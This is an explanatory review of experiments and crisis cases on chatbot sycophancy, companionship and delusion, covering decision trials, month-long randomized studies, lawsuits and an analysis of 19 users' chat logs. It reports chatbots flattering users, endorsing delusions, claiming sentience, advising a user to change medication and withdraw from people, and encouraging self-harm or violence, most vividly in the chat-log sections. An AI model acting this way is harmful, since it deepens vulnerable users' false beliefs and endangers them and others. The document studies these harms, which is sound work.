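Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether a chatbot's agreement changes what people choose when money is at stake, which experiments on personal disputes and political ratings do not show. The study involved 1,510 Americans and 30 kinds of decision, most with real payments. The decisions included dividing money with a stranger, investing in a fund, estimating a tax bill and choosing how many dull counting jobs to take on.

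Each person faced ten of these decisions. They first said which way they were leaning, such as towards giving a stranger a small or a substantial amount. For each decision, they were then randomly assigned to choose without a chat, talk to an ordinary chatbot, or talk to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chats lasted about three minutes and usually began with a message that stated the leaning.

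The measure of influence was the gap between the average choices of people who leaned one way and people who leaned the other. If a chatbot pushes everyone further in the direction they were already going, the gap widens:

change in gap = (effect on those leaning up) − (effect on those leaning down)

On average, the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their first inclination. Without a chat, the choices of those leaning up and those leaning down were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chatbot lowered the choices of those leaning up by 0.113 and raised the choices of those leaning down by 0.103, so the gap shrank by 0.216, or about a fifth.

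This happened even though the chatbot was sycophantic. It was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Its sycophancy was typical. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, every one gave more supporting considerations than opposing ones, and about two thirds were less one-sided than the experiment's chatbot.

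The result also surprised most specialists. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

The likely explanation is that the other 38% of considerations were often new to the user. Someone who has already thought of the reasons for a choice may learn more from one reason against it than from hearing those reasons again. For example, when one participant was leaning towards committing to more counting jobs, the chatbot replied that this could boost earnings but warned that repetitive work can feel longer than people expect. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations.

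With the more sycophantic chatbot, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the moderating effect almost disappeared. The gap was 0.03 standard deviations smaller than with no chat, with an interval of about −0.10 to +0.04 based on the standard error. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, the extra agreement pushed people about 0.18 standard deviations towards their initial leaning, but only back to roughly where they would have been without a conversation.

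Both chatbots made people more confident that their final choice was right. The more sycophantic one raised confidence more than the ordinary one did, but apparently improved accuracy less.

Ceiling effects account for part of the main result. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so a person who had already chosen the option they leaned towards could only switch away from it. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with ratings of certainty, the ordinary chatbot's moderating effect fell from about 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. The effect was still clearly different from zero, and in most other tasks people's choices were not close to the ends of the scale.

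A more serious limitation is that participants formed their leanings moments before the conversation, and few people have an emotional stake in how many counting jobs to accept. Conlon and Schwardmann say that agreement may have stronger effects when someone's identity or ego is involved. Both are involved when someone believes they have made a historic discovery.

Their results do match those of the other experiments on how a chatbot's agreement influences people. The share of supporting considerations predicted the effect on choices better than agreement did, and flattery predicted it least. Rathje and colleagues traced more extreme views to one-sided facts, and Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone made no difference to people's judgements. A chatbot can apparently be friendly without much harming someone's judgement if it still mentions what the person has overlooked.

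### Do people want more agreement?

A pleasant tone could still matter by bringing people back. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated the affirming AI as better and more trustworthy, and said they were more likely to return to it. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

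In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though this difference could be due to chance. They didn't ask for AI advice more often on the decisions where it polarized them more. People may like a chatbot that agrees with them but see no benefit in more agreement than current models provide.

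### Is agreement a form of persuasion?

Under El-Sayed and colleagues' broad definition, it is. Whether agreement makes any difference to what people do is a separate matter.

A chatbot's agreement may not change what people do. Someone who describes a quarrel in a way that makes them look blameless learns nothing new when the chatbot agrees, and may behave as they would have without asking. The decision experiment supports this view, because even a chatbot instructed to build people's confidence barely changed their choices compared with no chat.

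Alternatively, agreement may remove a check that would have stopped the user. People normally mention a plan to a friend, partner or doctor before acting on it, and that person might object. If a chatbot takes that person's place and doesn't object, it can change the outcome without giving the user a new idea. The 25-point difference in apologies shows how much an objection can matter.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, use a simple task to show how a chatbot's agreement can leave a wrong belief untested. Participants tried to work out a hidden rule, which was that all the numbers were even. If someone guesses that the numbers must rise by two, a chatbot that offers 4, 6, 8 and then 10, 12, 14 gives correct examples, but they fit the wrong guess as well as the actual rule. A random set of even numbers, such as 8, 2, 20, would expose the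 mistake.

The agreeable chatbot draws its examples from the distribution implied by the user's hypothesis instead of the one implied by the true rule. These examples fit the hypothesis whether or not it is true, so they are not evidence either way. A user who mistakes them for a fair sample will still grow more confident, and repeating this produces the feedback loop that Chandra and colleagues model.

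An ordinary chatbot behaved much like one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Participants who saw random examples found the rule 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as those who talked to the ordinary chatbot. This comparison shows that people did better with unbiased evidence than with the chatbot. It doesn't show whether they would have done better alone, so a user with no other source of evidence may have lost nothing by talking to the chatbot.

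The same reasoning limits what the decision experiment can show. People in its no-chat group didn't talk to a friend either. They went straight from their leaning to their choice, so the chatbot had no outside check to remove. Both views predict the finding of no difference between an agreeable chatbot and no chatbot.

Outcomes measured after the conversation would better show whether a chatbot's agreement removes a check on people or only reveals intentions they already had. If it removes a check, people should be less likely to seek a second opinion afterwards. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral AI, then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough (d = 0.26) and expected that making the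 other person understand would take more effort (d = 0.18). These are small effects on feelings and expectations, and the experiment did not record whether anyone cancelled a conversation with the other person. But there is no obvious reason why agreement would produce these effects if it only revealed existing intentions.

Researchers could also test how people respond to later objections by having a chatbot validate one group and not another, then giving both groups the same counterargument. If the validated group changed their views less, the chatbot would have made them less responsive to an objection as well as failing to raise one itself. There is reason to expect this, because Rathje and colleagues found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, so someone used to agreement may dismiss a critic as biased too.

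Whether people act is the most important outcome and the hardest to interpret. A trial would need to compare people who consult an agreeable chatbot with people who seek advice as they normally would, and follow both groups long enough to see who acts. If the same proportion eventually act in each group, but sooner in the chatbot group, agreement has changed only the timing. That could still be serious if waiting would have given someone time to reconsider.

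The effect should also depend on how much doubt a person has, because an objection can't stop someone who would ignore it. Brooks repeatedly asked for reassurance, which is hard to explain if ChatGPT was only agreeing with a belief he had already settled on, and he listened when Gemini finally objected.

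## Randomized trials lasting weeks

Most of the experiments described so far lasted minutes, so they can't show whether a chatbot's influence builds up over weeks of daily conversation or gets stronger once the chatbot seems like a friend. Several research teams have randomly assigned people to weeks of chatting, or to a chatbot that behaves like a companion. They mostly measured loneliness, attachment and dependence, not opinions. These outcomes matter because users in several crisis cases grew close to a chatbot while withdrawing from the people around them.

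### Daily use and loneliness

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to typed chat, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to a subject that was personal, non-personal or up to the participant. Neither the chat format nor the subject had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes, which were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. This result comes from a revised analysis, which replaces some differences between groups that Fang and colleagues reported in March 2025.

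Participants could talk for longer than five minutes, and those who did tended to be lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. These correlations are small, and they don't establish causation because the trial didn't randomize how long people talked. Chatting more may make people lonelier, lonely people may chat more, or something else, such as a bad month, could cause both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign people at random to different amounts of time, such as five minutes or an hour a day. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, found that people's preferences about whom to talk to about personal matters shifted from humans towards AI, but only when their conversations turned personal.

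Loneliness and socializing both fell very slightly across the whole sample over the four weeks. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) note in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so ChatGPT may not have caused these changes.

In one trial, researchers randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Word games are a sensible comparison because people also play them daily and alone, by typing words into an app. Participants sent in timed screenshots, which showed that both groups kept to the task on about 6.6 days a week.

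Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a questionnaire about friendships, support and belonging) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but this difference had disappeared by day 21.

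The chatbot also did not seem especially habit-forming. Four weeks after the trial, 14 of 65 people from the Replika group said they had kept using it after the trial ended, and only six were still using it. In the Wordle group, 40 of 65 said they had kept playing. However, Wordle is a demanding standard for habit formation, and people who download a companion app because they want one may respond differently from people randomly assigned one.

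The trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, so it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It is reasonable evidence against a large average effect on loneliness but weak evidence against a small one. Guingrich and Graziano also compared the 31 Replika users who showed the most signs of psychological vulnerability, such as low self-esteem and existing mental health conditions, to the other 47. The more vulnerable users did not report a greater impact on their relationships, but this comparison used even smaller groups.

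Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested the effect of taking AI away from people who already used it. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The Replika trial would not have detected an effect this small.

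People who gave up AI for two weeks also reported more social interactions each day, and the gap between the groups widened over time. Two weeks after the trial ended, their loneliness was still lower, by 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered the final survey. Neither their general well-being nor their working hours changed measurably.

About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that when they went without AI, they asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have typed into a chatbot. So a chatbot may reduce contact with other people simply by being convenient, even without an emotional bond. That fits the idea that chatbots can remove an outside check on a person's plans, although Zhao and colleagues did not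 measure whether going without AI improved anyone's judgement.

Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and may have expected their social lives to benefit. The one-day group also gave up AI, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it. That could mean that years of habit matter more than daily use, but neither was randomly assigned, and long-standing users differ from newer ones in other ways.

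### When the chatbot acts like a friend

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how much a chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have lived experiences and showed interest in the user. A relationship-avoiding one was cold and formal.

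To control this precisely, the researchers trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a language model's internal activity. Adding it to the open model Llama 3.1 70B made the replies warmer and more personal, and subtracting it made them colder. They used five settings, from −1 (coldest) through 0 (unmodified) to +1 (warmest). In simulated tests, users could often override a written instruction by asking the model to change its style, but they could not easily undo the steering this way.

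The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed emotional or political subjects, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares average scores for the warmer and colder settings on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Difference | Change over four weeks |
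|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Faded, from about 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Stayed flat |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Faded |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Grew, mainly in the last week |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | Stayed flat after the first week |

The friendlier chatbots' advantage in enjoyment therefore shrank over time, while the sadness they left people with grew. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the distinction in addiction research between liking something and wanting it. The results support that comparison only weakly. Sadness also grew among people with the colder chatbots, and the steeper rise with the friendlier ones was barely significant. Much of the increase came in the week before participants lost the chatbot, when some sadness would be normal.

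The researchers also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their sadness at parting rose while their enjoyment fell. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The estimate rises to one in 11 when people who discuss emotional subjects with a relationship-seeking chatbot are compared with people who discuss politics with a relationship-avoiding one. This classification is far from a clinical diagnosis. It depends on the direction of each trend, so someone whose ratings barely moved can count as dependent.

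Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers also rated 100 commercial and open models on the same behaviour. The typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a setting of about +0.28, already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment.

Using a relationship-seeking chatbot for four weeks had no detectable effect on mental health. The estimated effect on emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and well-being, was 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05). The estimated effect on social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Both intervals are narrow enough to rule out even an average effect conventionally considered small. People who discussed emotional subjects ended with emotional health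 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics.

Giving the chatbot memory of earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how much participants liked it, though they clearly noticed the memory. Even participants whose chatbot had no memory rated the warmer versions 13 points more personalized. So when users say a chatbot knew them unusually well, some may be describing its manner as well as its memory.

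The setting changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of settings than participants experienced. Some of the attachment may therefore have come from the model agreeing with participants more.

#### One conversation compared with a month

Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial with 1,506 people, who had a single conversation and returned about a month later. After four weeks of conversations in the first trial, people with the relationship-seeking chatbot were 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship than people with the relationship-avoiding one. In the single-conversation trial, the difference was 1.3 points, which could easily have been due to chance.

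Beliefs about AI followed the same pattern. Talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month raised people's belief that AI really is conscious and has feelings by 4.9 points. After one conversation, the difference was 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Nobody had instructed the chatbot to argue that AI is conscious, although it did express emotions and claim to have experiences. The shift over the month was small, and most participants still thought AI was not conscious, but this is some of the closest experimental evidence to the crisis cases in which users came to believe there was someone or something inside the chatbot.

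These comparisons do not prove that repetition strengthens the effect, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other and measured the effects at different times. People in the month-long trial answered straight after their last conversation, while the others had not spoken to the chatbot for weeks. The smaller effects in the second group could reflect forgetting as much as having fewer conversations. A group that had one conversation immediately before the final survey would have separated these two explanations.

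At the end of the month-long trial, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot instead of finishing the study immediately. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single conversation. But people with relationship-seeking chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with relationship-avoiding ones, so much of this behavior may be politeness or familiarity.

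Each week, participants also discussed moral dilemmas and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity, in tasks designed to measure the chatbot's influence over them. Kirk and colleagues left those results for a separate paper. Their 2025 paper shows that a relationship-seeking chatbot increases attachment, but not whether attached people are easier to persuade. Knowing that would be especially useful for explaining the gap between experiments and crises.

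### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to that question by studying advice. In their longest experiment, they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to talk to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to have no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks. They chose from a list of personal subjects, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers designed the list so that uncritical support could do some harm.

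People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one (d = 0.19). The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks, with no sign that it grew.

The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). At that effect size, a random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time. The groups spent similar amounts of time with other people (d = −0.03), so any harm at this stage was to how people felt about their relationships rather than how much they socialized. Because the comparison is with a neutral chatbot, we can't tell how much of the difference came from agreement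 lowering satisfaction and how much from neutral advice raising it.

Ibrahim and colleagues think that satisfaction fell because people began judging the humans in their lives against the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13 points, even though both groups felt about equally well understood by other people. The narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the effect itself, because the study didn't randomize how understood people felt.

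Participants also said they were more likely to act on the sycophantic chatbot's advice, which was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice. An agreeable chatbot could therefore influence how people treat each other without seeming to steer them, although stated intentions are weaker evidence than recorded behavior.

Of the measures taken after each conversation, only participants' sense of being understood by the chatbot rose over time. It rose in both the neutral and sycophantic groups, and faster in the sycophantic one, even though the chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations. Certainty and mood stayed flat or declined slightly. A delusional spiral requires growing certainty, which did not appear here. But participants discussed different problems from one session to the next, so the chatbot had little opportunity to strengthen any single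 belief.

The rise in feeling understood also conflicts with Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which that feeling declined by 1.7 points a week across all versions of the chatbot. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day trial, closeness grew with each session. The trials used different models, subjects and questions, and half of Kirk and colleagues' participants discussed British policy, a topic that may not make people feel deeply understood. Until someone tests these differences directly, it is too early to say whether relationships with chatbots generally deepen or weaken over time.

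The same uncertainty applies to which chatbots people prefer. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, 54.6% of people preferred the sycophantic chatbot after only three turns with each version, so their choice reflects a first impression. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the friendly chatbot lost 62% of its initial advantage in engagement by the twentieth session. Developers who tune chatbots on early ratings may therefore overestimate how much people will like them later.

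### Short conversations and rare harms

These trials make it unlikely that the crisis cases happened because a few minutes of daily conversation steadily worsens most people's mental health or makes most people withdraw from others. With hundreds or thousands of participants, the trials should have detected such an effect within a month. They found small effects on loneliness and satisfaction and larger ones on attachment, and these effects did not consistently grow.

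These trials provide much less evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for most of the day. Fang and colleagues' trial required less than two and a half hours of conversation over a month, and the Replika trial required three and a half hours. Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours in three weeks. An effect that depends on losing sleep or having no time for other people could not appear in so few hours of conversation.

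In most of the trials, participants worked from prompts or a list of topics and moved on to a new one in the next session, whereas someone absorbed in a supposed discovery returns to the same idea every day. Participants in the Replika trial could talk about anything, but it was the smallest of the trials.

Some participants were not healthy, as the Replika trial shows. Still, someone who signs up for a paid study and completes surveys on schedule for weeks is probably in a steadier state than someone entering a manic episode. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that their main effects were stronger in people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary differences between people, but these traits are not measures of mania or psychosis.

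Rare harms are hard to detect even in a perfectly representative trial. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had a button for reporting harm, but used it only to report technical problems. Suppose, then, that none of the 1,996 people who talked to the chatbot had a crisis. When an event happens to none of *n* people, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which here is 0.15%, or one person in 665. Among 100 million similar users, that rate would mean 150,000 crises. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but a trial of this size is too small to distinguish between these possibilities.

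Average effects can also miss severe harm to a small number of people. If a chatbot worsened the emotional health of one person in a thousand by three standard deviations, the group's average would change by only 0.003 standard deviations. The interval around Kirk and colleagues' estimate extends 0.05 in each direction, which is too wide to reveal a change that small.

Longer studies lack random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), for example, followed users of the companion app Character.AI for about a year, but they chose how much to use the app. Only 439 of the original 1,182 users returned for the second survey.

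## What the crisis cases record

Trials can easily miss rare harms, so most of what is known about them comes from records that lawyers, journalists, psychiatrists and researchers compiled after something had gone wrong. They had different purposes, and not all of them could read what the chatbot had written.

### Lawsuits, reporting and clinical notes

A lawsuit's complaint gives one side's account, and the lawyers choose which parts of the chat history to quote, though they may have all of it. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Charbel Habib describes the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias. He believes ChatGPT convinced Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer, and says that "flourishing" and the Greek word for it came up 32 times in three sessions. Even if accurate, that count doesn't show who raised the idea or what else the sessions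 contained. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, accuses OpenAI of negligence resulting in Mathias's death, a claim for a court to decide.

Some plaintiffs say they were already ill. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT worsened his illness by driving him deeper into delusions he had shared with it.

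Companies often respond to lawsuits by addressing their legal duty more than what happened. A woman is suing OpenAI in Florida over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI answers that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A judge could accept that answer without deciding whether ChatGPT influenced the gunman.

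Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states cite suicides and delusions as examples. They could in principle win by showing that the safety claims were misleading, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

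Press investigations are most useful when the reporter has the whole transcript, as The New York Times did for Allan Brooks. Interviews depend more on memory. CBS News reported that Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer, went to a beach in April 2025 for a date with a soulmate who never appeared. An interview is good evidence that she went, but her chat log would be better evidence of why she expected someone to be there.

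Psychiatrists' case reports can add a diagnosis and a medical history. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis or mania, but she was taking a prescribed stimulant and had gone about 36 hours without sleep. Either could have contributed, and a report on one patient can't separate their effects from the chatbot's. Larger collections of clinical notes, such as the Danish records in which researchers found 38 patients possibly harmed by chatbot use, usually contain less detail about each person.

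### Four people

#### Sewell Setzer III

Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after about ten months on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. He chose the character he talked to most, and their role-play became romantic and sexual. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that these conversations led to his death and that the character asked him to "come home" in their last exchange.

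The New York Times reported that a therapist had diagnosed Setzer with anxiety and a mood disorder. Garcia says his mental health declined after he began using the app. There is also a dispute over who made the conversations explicit. Character.AI said Setzer had written some of the most graphic replies himself, using a feature that let users edit a character's messages.

*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the lawsuit was settled. No jury therefore decided what caused his death. Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026. *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (Oregon Department of Justice, 2026) describes a filing in which a coalition of states raised concerns about the company's safety and privacy practices.

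#### Adam Raine

Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his distress. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. They say ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did.

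OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he'd had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that he had got around its safeguards. The two sides' counts are compatible, because a message urging someone to call a crisis line also mentions suicide. Neither count shows what ChatGPT wrote at the most dangerous moments, which is what matters.

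#### Allan Brooks

Brooks started the theory about numbers, but over three weeks ChatGPT wrote more than a million words of the conversation, while he wrote 90,000. His 300 hours come to about 14 hours a day. He had no history of mental illness, but professionals disagree about his mental state during those weeks. If he was manic, the long hours could have been a cause, a symptom, or both. His lawsuit is one of seven that two legal organizations filed against OpenAI in November 2025. Moore and colleagues note that the allegations in these suits included dependency, delusions and suicide.

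#### Eugene Torres

Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal questions. In May 2025 he asked it about the theory that reality is a computer simulation. Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that ChatGPT told him he was a soul placed inside a false world to help wake it up. It also advised him to change his medication and see less of other people. He was upset about a recent break-up, but he and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that would explain a break with reality.

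Torres's most dangerous period lasted about a week. When he eventually accused ChatGPT of lying, it agreed and claimed to have manipulated him and 12 other people. This reply is poor evidence of manipulation, because ChatGPT had no access to other people's conversations and was again affirming what Torres had just suggested. His case became public through a newspaper investigation, so there is no opposing legal account to compare it with.

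#### What differs between them

The four cases varied in length. The two teenagers used chatbots for months, whereas Torres's crisis developed within days of a single question. All four people had some earlier difficulty, but break-ups, divorces and anxiety are so common that no one can use them to predict who will have a crisis.

The legal cases against OpenAI won't resolve these disputes soon. California has been coordinating many of the private suits in a single proceeding. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 of them. On 1 December 2026, KQED reported that the families were still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

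### The chat logs of 19 users

The largest published analysis of delusional conversations avoids some of the problems of selective quotation by applying the same 28 labels to every message. Moore and colleagues obtained 4,761 conversations from 19 people, containing 391,562 messages. About half the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the idea that the AI was sentient. Six logs involved rituals, some of which users had invented to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot. One person died by suicide while messaging.

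The researchers looked for people who had been harmed by chatbots. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they advertised a survey about chatbots that might unintentionally cause harm and asked respondents to upload their logs. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who report emotional harm from AI, and journalists referred some participants whose stories they had investigated. The researchers excluded eight logs that were not in English, files that were hard to process, and logs without signs of delusion. Only four participants gave demographic information. Where the model was known, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, so the results may not apply to newer models.

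#### How reliable the labels are

There were too many messages to label by hand, so Google's Gemini 3 Flash labelled them. For each label, it scored how well a message fit from 0 to 10, using the three messages before it as context. Scores of at least 7, or 9 for some labels, counted as a match.

The researchers then checked 560 messages themselves. Agreement among the human raters was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement between Gemini and the human majority was 0.57. Moore and colleagues call this moderate to substantial, but most of Gemini's errors were matches that the human majority rejected. In the randomly drawn half of the sample, Gemini marked 49 matches and the human majority marked 25.

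Some labels were much more reliable than others. The percentages below are averages across users, and the last column shows how many of Gemini's matches a majority of the human raters confirmed.

| Chatbot behaviour | Share of its messages | Matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praising or encouraging the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Giving the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
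| Claiming abilities it lacks | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Summarizing what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsing a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claiming or implying that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressing romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

These confirmation rates are rough because each label had so few checks. Still, the figure for claims of sentience looks fairly dependable, while the figure for grand significance is probably much too high. Humans also disagreed with each other about grand significance, so the label may be too vague.

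Moore and colleagues report that the chatbots were sycophantic in more than 80% of their messages, although a figure caption in the same paper gives more than 70%. Both totals combine several labels, including praise, grand significance and summaries. A good counsellor might also summarise what someone has said to show that they have been understood, so the broad total is less informative than the individual labels. Praise and encouragement alone probably appeared in more than half of the chatbots' messages, even allowing for Gemini's errors.

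#### Replies to suicidal and violent thoughts

Two researchers read every user message that Gemini had labelled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the person's painful feelings 66.2% of the time. It discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time (about seven cases). A reply could count in more than one category.

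After violent messages, the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. (One sentence in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, which looks like a mix-up with the figure for discouragement.)

These percentages describe very few people. Only three users sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones. The researchers also hand-checked only a sample of Gemini's labels. They agreed with three of the ten labels for facilitating self-harm and three of the ten for facilitating violence. Replies to a clear threat may be easier to judge, but the exact rates deserve little weight.

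A single exchange can still clearly show that the safeguards failed, whatever the average rate. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first, and then told him to go ahead with her beside him if he still wanted to "burn them".

#### Affection and longer conversations

All 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot at least once, and 15 did so at least five times. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Some of this increase occurs because romantic messages cluster together in role-play.

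Moore and colleagues also found that romantic messages, from either side, predicted more than twice as many further messages in the conversation. This suggests that affection keeps people talking, but the calculation can't show that. It compares messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through a conversation, where the number still to come depends only on the total length:

messages remaining = total length × (1 − fraction completed)

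The result therefore mainly means that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. Affection might prolong a conversation, or people might become affectionate because they have been talking for so long. Moore and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

A few heavy users could also account for much of the pattern. Romantic messages made up about 9% of chatbot messages in the average user's log but about 22% of all chatbot messages, so they were concentrated in the largest logs. The calculation did not adjust for differences in users' habits.

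### How much more conversation the users had

The logs contain an average of about 20,600 messages per user. Conversations in the single-session experiments described earlier typically ran from three to about ten exchanges. A six-exchange conversation contains 12 messages, so the average user's log contains roughly 1,700 times as many.

A typical conversation in the logs was not especially long, however. The median was 14 messages, barely more than in an experiment. Two other differences produce the large ratio:

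- Each user had about 250 conversations on average, compared with one in most experiments.
- The average conversation was 82 messages long, about seven times as long as the experimental one. A small number of enormous conversations pulled this average far above the median. The longest had 5,067 messages.

Multiplying 250 by seven gives roughly the same ratio of 1,700.

The number of messages also varied widely between users. One person contributed 121,415 messages, or 31% of the total, while the smallest log had 125. The median user had 12,062, about 1,000 times as many as in the experiment. That user's log covers 801 days, an average of about 15 messages a day. This is like taking part in one short persuasion experiment every day for more than two years, although the real messages were probably much less evenly spread.

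Many of these messages were harmless. One user began by asking for career advice, and another by writing a screenplay. The total therefore measures exposure to a chatbot, not to manipulation or delusional content. But Gemini labelled 59,822 chatbot messages as endorsing a delusion, about 3,100 per user. Even if half of Gemini's labels were wrong, the average user would have received about 260 times as many messages endorsing delusions as the six chatbot messages of any kind in a six-exchange experiment.

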